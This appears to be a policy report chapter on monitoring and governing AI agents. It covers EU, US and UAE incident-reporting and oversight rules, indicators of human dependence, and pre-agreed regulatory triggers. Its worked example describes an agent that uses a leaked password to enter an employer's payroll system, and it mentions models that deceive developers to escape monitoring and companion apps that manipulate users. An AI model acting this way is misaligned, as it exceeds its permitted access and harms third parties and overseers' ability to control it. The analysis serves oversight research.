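| Indicator | Why it might change without a loss of influence | How it might miss a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions agents make | People delegate routine work that they can easily take back | People make the final decision but always follow the agent |
| Makeup of minimal coalitions | A committee is reorganised for unrelated reasons | An agent chooses the options |
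| Planted errors that people catch | The test errors become harder | People notice errors but can't act on them |
| How much control people say they have | Their answers reflect a recent election | They don't know what the agent has excluded |

A single indicator probably couldn't show gradual disempowerment across a society. Several indicators moving together would be stronger evidence, especially if they came from different sources and had different weaknesses. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend testing whether organisations could restore human decision-making. The bank could have people decide a random share of loans without agents for a month. If they no longer had the knowledge or authority to do so, the bank would have direct evidence that it couldn't easily reverse the change.

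## Who must monitor and report, and who acts on a warning?

A drill may show that a bank's staff can no longer cope without their agent, but the result is useful only if someone is required to act on it. Current laws create many duties to record, monitor and report what an AI system does. Almost all of these duties concern a particular system or incident, so they deal much better with an agent breaking into a computer than with people gradually losing a skill.

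### Present duties

The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, meaning those used for listed purposes such as hiring or assessing creditworthiness, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. Separate rules cover providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable models. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The bank's account-opening agent would probably be high-risk if it also decided who gets an overdraft, because it would then be assessing creditworthiness.

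The text of the main duties is online in the European Commission's *Article 26*, *Article 72* and *Article 73*, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*.

| Duty | Who has it | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs (Articles 12 and 26) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | The system records events automatically, and the deployer keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | December 2, 2027 (August 2, 2028 for regulated products) |
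| Monitor use (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow the provider's instructions, and suspend use if the system presents a risk | The same dates |
| Monitor after release (Article 72) | Providers of high-risk systems | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime | Formally, August 2, 2026 |
| Report incidents (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | Tell the national authority within 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Formally, August 2, 2026 |
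| Report incidents (Article 55) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Tell the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" | August 2, 2025 |

The later dates come from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that, of the duties in the table, the law delays only those in Chapter III of the Act, which defines high-risk systems and includes Articles 12 and 26. It doesn't delay Articles 72 and 73, which are in Chapter IX. Read literally, the Act already requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, although the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply yet. The Commission has until September 2027 to issue guidance on monitoring plans, so these duties will probably have little practical effect before the end of 2027. Even then, a system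 that was already on the market will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly.

In the United States, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with the most computing power to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report incidents too. Under New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 1, 2027, developers have 72 hours to report. Gardhouse and colleagues note that because both laws focus on large developers, they avoid the problem of classifying systems but may miss capable agents from smaller companies.

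Few companies have to submit to regular outside audits. In the EU, most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance before they sell a system. The Omnibus lets the AI Office inspect premises, appoint independent auditors, and order companies to give access to a system and preserve their records. But these powers mainly cover companies that make both the system and its underlying model, and AI in very large online platforms. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any.

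The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes further, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

The EU also bans some AI systems. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit weaknesses related to age, disability or poverty in a similarly harmful way. The Omnibus did not change the rule on manipulation, but it added bans, effective December 2, 2026, on AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual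 abuse material.

The harm requirement limits what that rule can do about everyday manipulation. If a companion app keeps a user for another minute by hinting that it has one more thing to say, a regulator would struggle to show that the extra minute caused significant harm. A pattern repeated every night for a year might qualify, but Article 5 doesn't require anyone to look for such a pattern or report it.

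### When an agent enters a stranger's system

Suppose that in March 2028 a European bank uses an AI agent to open accounts and decide on overdrafts. The bank bought the agent from a software company, which built it on another company's model. While trying to confirm an applicant's income, the agent finds a leaked password and uses it to log in to an employer's payroll system, where it reads 400 people's salaries. The bank notices the next morning.

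Its lawyers must first decide whether this is a "serious incident". Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Nobody has died and nothing is broken, so only the last category could apply. Reading 400 salaries without permission probably breaches data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, but the companies could dispute that.

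If the incident is serious, the duties are as follows:

| Who must report | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | The software company first, then the national authority | Immediately |
| The software company | The national authority | Once it finds a likely causal link, and at most 15 days after it or, where applicable, the bank becomes aware |
| The model's provider, if the model has systemic risk | The AI Office | Without undue delay |
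| The national authority | The European Commission | Immediately |
| Nobody | The employer | No deadline |

The national authority must also take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. Up to 22 days could therefore pass between the bank's discovery and an official response. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance says that if nobody knows where the incident happened, the company should report it where the deployer has its business. Without such a rule, a company could lose days working out which country contains the computer its agent entered.

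"Without undue delay" is vague, but a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives providers that sign it five days to make an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta. The Commission has also published a reporting template for these providers, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

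But the model's provider may not know that anything happened. It processed the agent's text but didn't run its tools, and Article 73 doesn't require the software company to tell the provider. If the cause is a fault in the model, agents at eleven other banks may also be looking for passwords.

Most surprisingly, none of these rules requires anyone to tell the employer (last row of the table), even though the employer can change the password and warn its staff. Data protection law gives the employer 72 hours to notify its own regulator of a breach, but only from when the employer finds out. An authority could decide to contact the employer, and most companies would presumably do so themselves, if only to limit their liability. But OpenAI took 83 days to tell Services Australia, which suggests that this can't be taken for granted.

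California's law wouldn't require a report of the payroll intrusion, because the intrusion doesn't meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident. That definition covers catastrophic harm, theft of a model's weights or loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. New York's law has a similarly high threshold.

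Small changes to the case would also remove most of the European duties. If the agent had been comparing prices for a retailer, it wouldn't be high-risk, and neither the retailer nor the software company would have to report anything under the Act. If the intrusion had happened in December 2026, the bank's duties wouldn't have applied yet. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system or model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Most of the intrusions companies disclosed in 2026 occurred during training or testing. It is unclear whether a test that accidentally reaches a real website counts as a test in real-world conditions.

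All the EU deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they don't shorten the time it takes to notice one. They could still have helped in Australia's case. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by August 12, so a 15-day limit would have expired on August 27, two weeks before the company wrote to the agency.

### When dependence rises slowly

Suppose the same bank's agent works perfectly for five years. In the first annual drill without it, staff complete 300 applications a day. In the fifth, they complete 200 and miss twice as many forged documents.

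Article 73 doesn't apply, because nothing has gone wrong with the system and nobody has been harmed. Article 72 requires the software company to monitor the agent's performance, which improves every year. The company must also check that the agent still meets the Act's design requirements, which include helping the people who oversee it to stay aware of automation bias. This check could lead the company to track how often officers override the agent, but not how well they would manage without it.

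Article 26 comes closer, because it requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. The bank may therefore be in breach if its officers can't recognise a forgery, and it would then have to train them or find others. But it wouldn't have to tell anyone about the decline. A bank with three excellent supervisors could also comply even if it had nobody left to process ordinary applications.

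The model's provider has a broader duty under Article 55, which requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act defines these to include foreseeable harm to "society as a whole". Widespread dependence seems to fit that description, but a systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a bank can become dependent on an ordinary one. The code of practice names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, but each provider decides whether dependence is one of them, and it has little reason to look hard because it earns money from that dependence.

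The American laws address the problem less directly. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so a gradual loss of skill does not qualify, however much harm it eventually does.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to have exit plans for outside technology services that support critical functions, and supervisors can ask to see them. A supervisor could also insist on a drill to test whether the plan works. The exit-plan requirement is probably the strongest existing tool against operational dependence, but it covers only finance. A bank may also be able to satisfy it by planning to replace one provider's agent with another's, which wouldn't preserve any human skill.

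Even if the agent fails and applications pile up for weeks, the AI Act may not require a report. The two-day deadline applies to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and the backlog may not count as irreversible because the bank will eventually clear it.

Article 26 of the Act could make matters worse. It requires the bank to suspend its agent if it has reason to think that the agent presents a risk. This is a sensible precaution for a bank with capable staff, but for the bank in its fifth year, suspension would send 1,000 applications a day to people who can process 200. Knowing this, the bank would have a reason to decide that the agent presents no risk.

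### Does the EU rely too much on reports before sale?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act "largely relies on reporting that takes place prior to market placement". They think lawmakers treated an AI system as a product with clear limits and fairly stable risks. But an agent's risks depend on the tools and permissions it gets later, so a provider's report before sale may be accurate and still omit the most important risks.

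This claim is too strong as a description of the whole Act. Article 72 requires monitoring throughout a system's lifetime, including, where relevant, monitoring of how the system interacts with other AI systems. Articles 26, 55 and 73 also create duties after release. Gardhouse and colleagues discuss most of these provisions, so they are evidently making a narrower point about what regulators learn and when.

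They have a good case on that point. The data collected under Article 72 goes to the provider. An authority can request the technical documentation, which includes the monitoring plan, but the provider doesn't have to send the authority its results each month. The provider has to report to the authority without being asked only after a serious incident. Even then, Gardhouse and colleagues note, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate but has no specific duty to report its findings.

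The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system that should help authorities identify harmful patterns. Reporting could help them see that several serious incidents have the same cause. It won't help them find patterns in weaker signals, such as three suspicious accounts at each of twelve banks, because none of those banks has an incident serious enough to report.

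The Act is also weak on deployers and tools, the two places where an agent meets the outside world. Deployers, who are closest to what an agent does, must monitor it according to the provider's instructions, but it is unclear whether they must adopt every oversight measure the provider recommends. Companies that make tools for agents mostly fall outside the Act's categories. The Omnibus does require a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its tools, so the sanctions company would have to agree to give the software company certain information. But it exempts free, open-source tools, which probably include many of the thousands of servers on GitHub.

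More reports would help only if someone had time to read them. The AI Office had 125 staff across six units in late 2025, and most of them didn't work on enforcing rules for agents. METR had about 30 people working solely on the risks of capable agents. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. The Omnibus promises the office "adequate resources" without giving a number, but it lets the office recover the cost of enforcement from companies that break the rules.

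Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that regulators should be able to continuously observe how agents behave, and that the AI Office or another central body should pool information that companies already collect. They don't specify how this would work in practice. At least one government says it has built something similar for its own agents.

### The UAE's control tower

The United Arab Emirates plans to move half of its federal services and operations to AI agents within two years. Gulf News' *Every federal AI agent will be monitored* reports that every federal agent will have to connect to a central "control tower", which logs its actions and reasoning. Omar Al Olama, the minister responsible for AI, said people and AI systems continuously audit these records to check that agents stay within their authority.

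This is the most centralised design considered here, and it would solve several problems that private companies have. The tower can use one clock and one set of identifiers, so investigators could follow a run from the tax authority to another ministry without asking anyone for their logs. They could also see whether agents at twelve agencies all began making the same mistake after a model update. The government can impose this because it controls the agencies that deploy the agents.

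Nothing reported so far shows how well the tower works. Gulf News does not report how many agents are connected, what share of harmful actions the auditors catch, how many false alarms there are or how quickly anyone can stop an agent. The account of the tower's design and operation rests on what Al Olama said at a World Economic Forum panel in Dubai. He may well be right, but he is promoting the programme that the tower is supposed to check.

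The design creates risks of its own. An attacker who got into the tower could learn about every federal service. A fault in the tower could leave all of those services unmonitored, or stop them all if agents stop when they lose the connection. Because the government also sets the target for adopting agents, an auditor inside it may hesitate to report something that would delay meeting that target. An outside body with access to the logs would have less to lose by reporting it.

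Some of the protection comes from restricting agents before monitoring them. Al Olama said officials had mapped all government services and found that about 30% were too risky for agents, and that decisions affecting someone's livelihood were a "red line". He also said the institution deploying an agent is responsible for any harm to citizens. If agencies follow these rules, they may prevent more harm than the tower does.

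American agencies have taken a more decentralised approach. At an event that MeriTalk (2026) covered in October, Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies with shrinking budgets could keep a person involved at every step, and preferred to restrict AI agents' privileges and monitor them continuously. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection insisted that a human always be involved. Letting each agency decide avoids a single point of failure and makes it possible to compare approaches, but a fault that affects several agencies would be harder to spot.

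Neither arrangement would detect growing dependence on agents. The tower records what agents do, so someone would have to test separately whether civil servants can still renew a document without one.

### Who should watch the whole society?

Four kinds of organisation could plausibly track dependence, manipulation and concentration across a country. None currently combines the power to act, the necessary information and good incentives.

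| Organisation | Powers | Information | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing sector regulators | Can order firms to change, and often fine them | Confidential data about their own sector | Get the blame for failures in their sector, but may avoid confronting an important industry |
| AI security institutes | Usually can only advise | Technical expertise, and early access to models by agreement | Have no product to sell, but need companies' goodwill to keep their access |
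| A national observatory | Could collect data by law, but not intervene | Repeated surveys, drills and totals from many companies | Depends on a reputation for accuracy, so may be slow to warn |
| Independent researchers | Can publish | Whatever companies share or the law makes them share | Gain from exposing problems, but also from striking results, and depend on short grants |

The case for sector regulators is that they already have the power to act on a warning. If a bank does badly in a drill, its supervisor can make it hire people, and the supervisor knows enough about banking to judge whether the bank's plan is realistic. But even well-resourced regulators need time to build the capacity to monitor AI, as the financial authorities' patchy data shows, and others may have no one who understands agents. Some weaknesses also have no regulator, such as loneliness among users of companion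 apps or the need for job applicants to send five times as many applications because everyone has an agent.

An AI security institute understands the technology better. Britain's has worked with the Bank of England on payment tools. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it pays senior technical staff $126,000 to $175,000, compared with $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office. But understanding how models behave doesn't mean the institute understands how receptionists or bank officers behave, and it can't compel a company to share usage data.

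An observatory would be best suited to tracking slow changes, which requires running the same survey in the same way for ten years. National statistics offices already do this for employment and prices, and many can legally require businesses to answer. An observatory could follow the same people and organisations over time and run the drills that no single company would pay for. However, it would have to rely on others to act, and its reports could easily go unread.

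Independent researchers are most useful as a check on the others. When access is voluntary, the company controls the sample, as in Anthropic's pilot. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a stronger model, because it lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks. A similar right to request data from AI providers would need the user privacy protections discussed earlier, and would only help if researchers had the money to use it.

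It is probably best to separate measurement from enforcement. An observatory would be responsible for the indicators and publish them on fixed dates, institutes would help design the tests, researchers would check the results, and each sector regulator would have to respond to findings about its sector. The weakness is that a regulator could still decide to wait for the next report before acting on a worrying one.

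### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger is a rule that requires a named body to act when an indicator reaches a set level. It must specify the indicator, the level, the body, the action and the deadline. For example, if a bank's officers catch 70 or fewer of 100 planted forgeries without their agent's help, the financial supervisor must order a second drill within three months.

Banking already has a well-known trigger for regulatory action. In the 1980s, American supervisors let many failing savings institutions stay open, which increased the eventual losses. Under a 1991 law, regulators must normally take control of a bank within 90 days once its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets. Officials can close a bank under this rule without having to show that it won't recover.

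The same reasoning applies to AI agents. The downsides of acting on a warning are immediate and visible, while the harm it prevents is uncertain, so there is always a reason to wait. A rule requiring OpenAI's staff to pause the hacking test after the June alert would have removed the option to wait. It also helps to agree on the rule early, when nobody knows which company it will hurt.

The main objection is that nobody knows where to set the threshold. Regulators could draw on decades of bank failures when they chose a capital ratio, but there is no comparable record of organisations losing their agents. An indicator can also react too late. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Government Accountability Office found that the 1991 rule hadn't prevented heavy losses to the deposit insurance fund, partly because a bank's capital tends to fall only after its problems are well advanced. Goodhart's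 law also applies, because a bank could drill its officers in spotting planted forgeries and let every other skill decline.

Chance is a more manageable problem. If officers really catch 80% of forgeries, there is about a 1.1% chance that they will catch 70 or fewer out of 100 in one drill and set off a false trigger. In a country with 40 such banks, the chance of at least one false trigger in a given year is 36%. If officers' true rate has fallen to 65%, a drill will set off the trigger about 88% of the time.

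Requiring two bad drills in a row cuts the chance of a false trigger among the 40 banks to about 0.5%. It also lowers the chance of detecting the real decline to about 77% and adds a three-month delay. The supervisor can avoid much of this trade-off by responding to one bad drill with another drill, which is cheap, and to a second bad drill with an order to train or hire staff.

The choice of action matters at least as much as the threshold. If a bank's staff have lost their skills, switching off its AI agent would cause the failure that the trigger is meant to prevent, whereas hiring ten extra officers by mistake would cost only their salaries. Regulators could therefore start with triggers that require more measurement, more staff or a public explanation, and add automatic restrictions only after several years of results. They should also be able to override a trigger if they publish their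 reasons before the deadline. They could then discount a bad drill held during a flu outbreak, but would find it harder to justify discounting three bad drills in a row.
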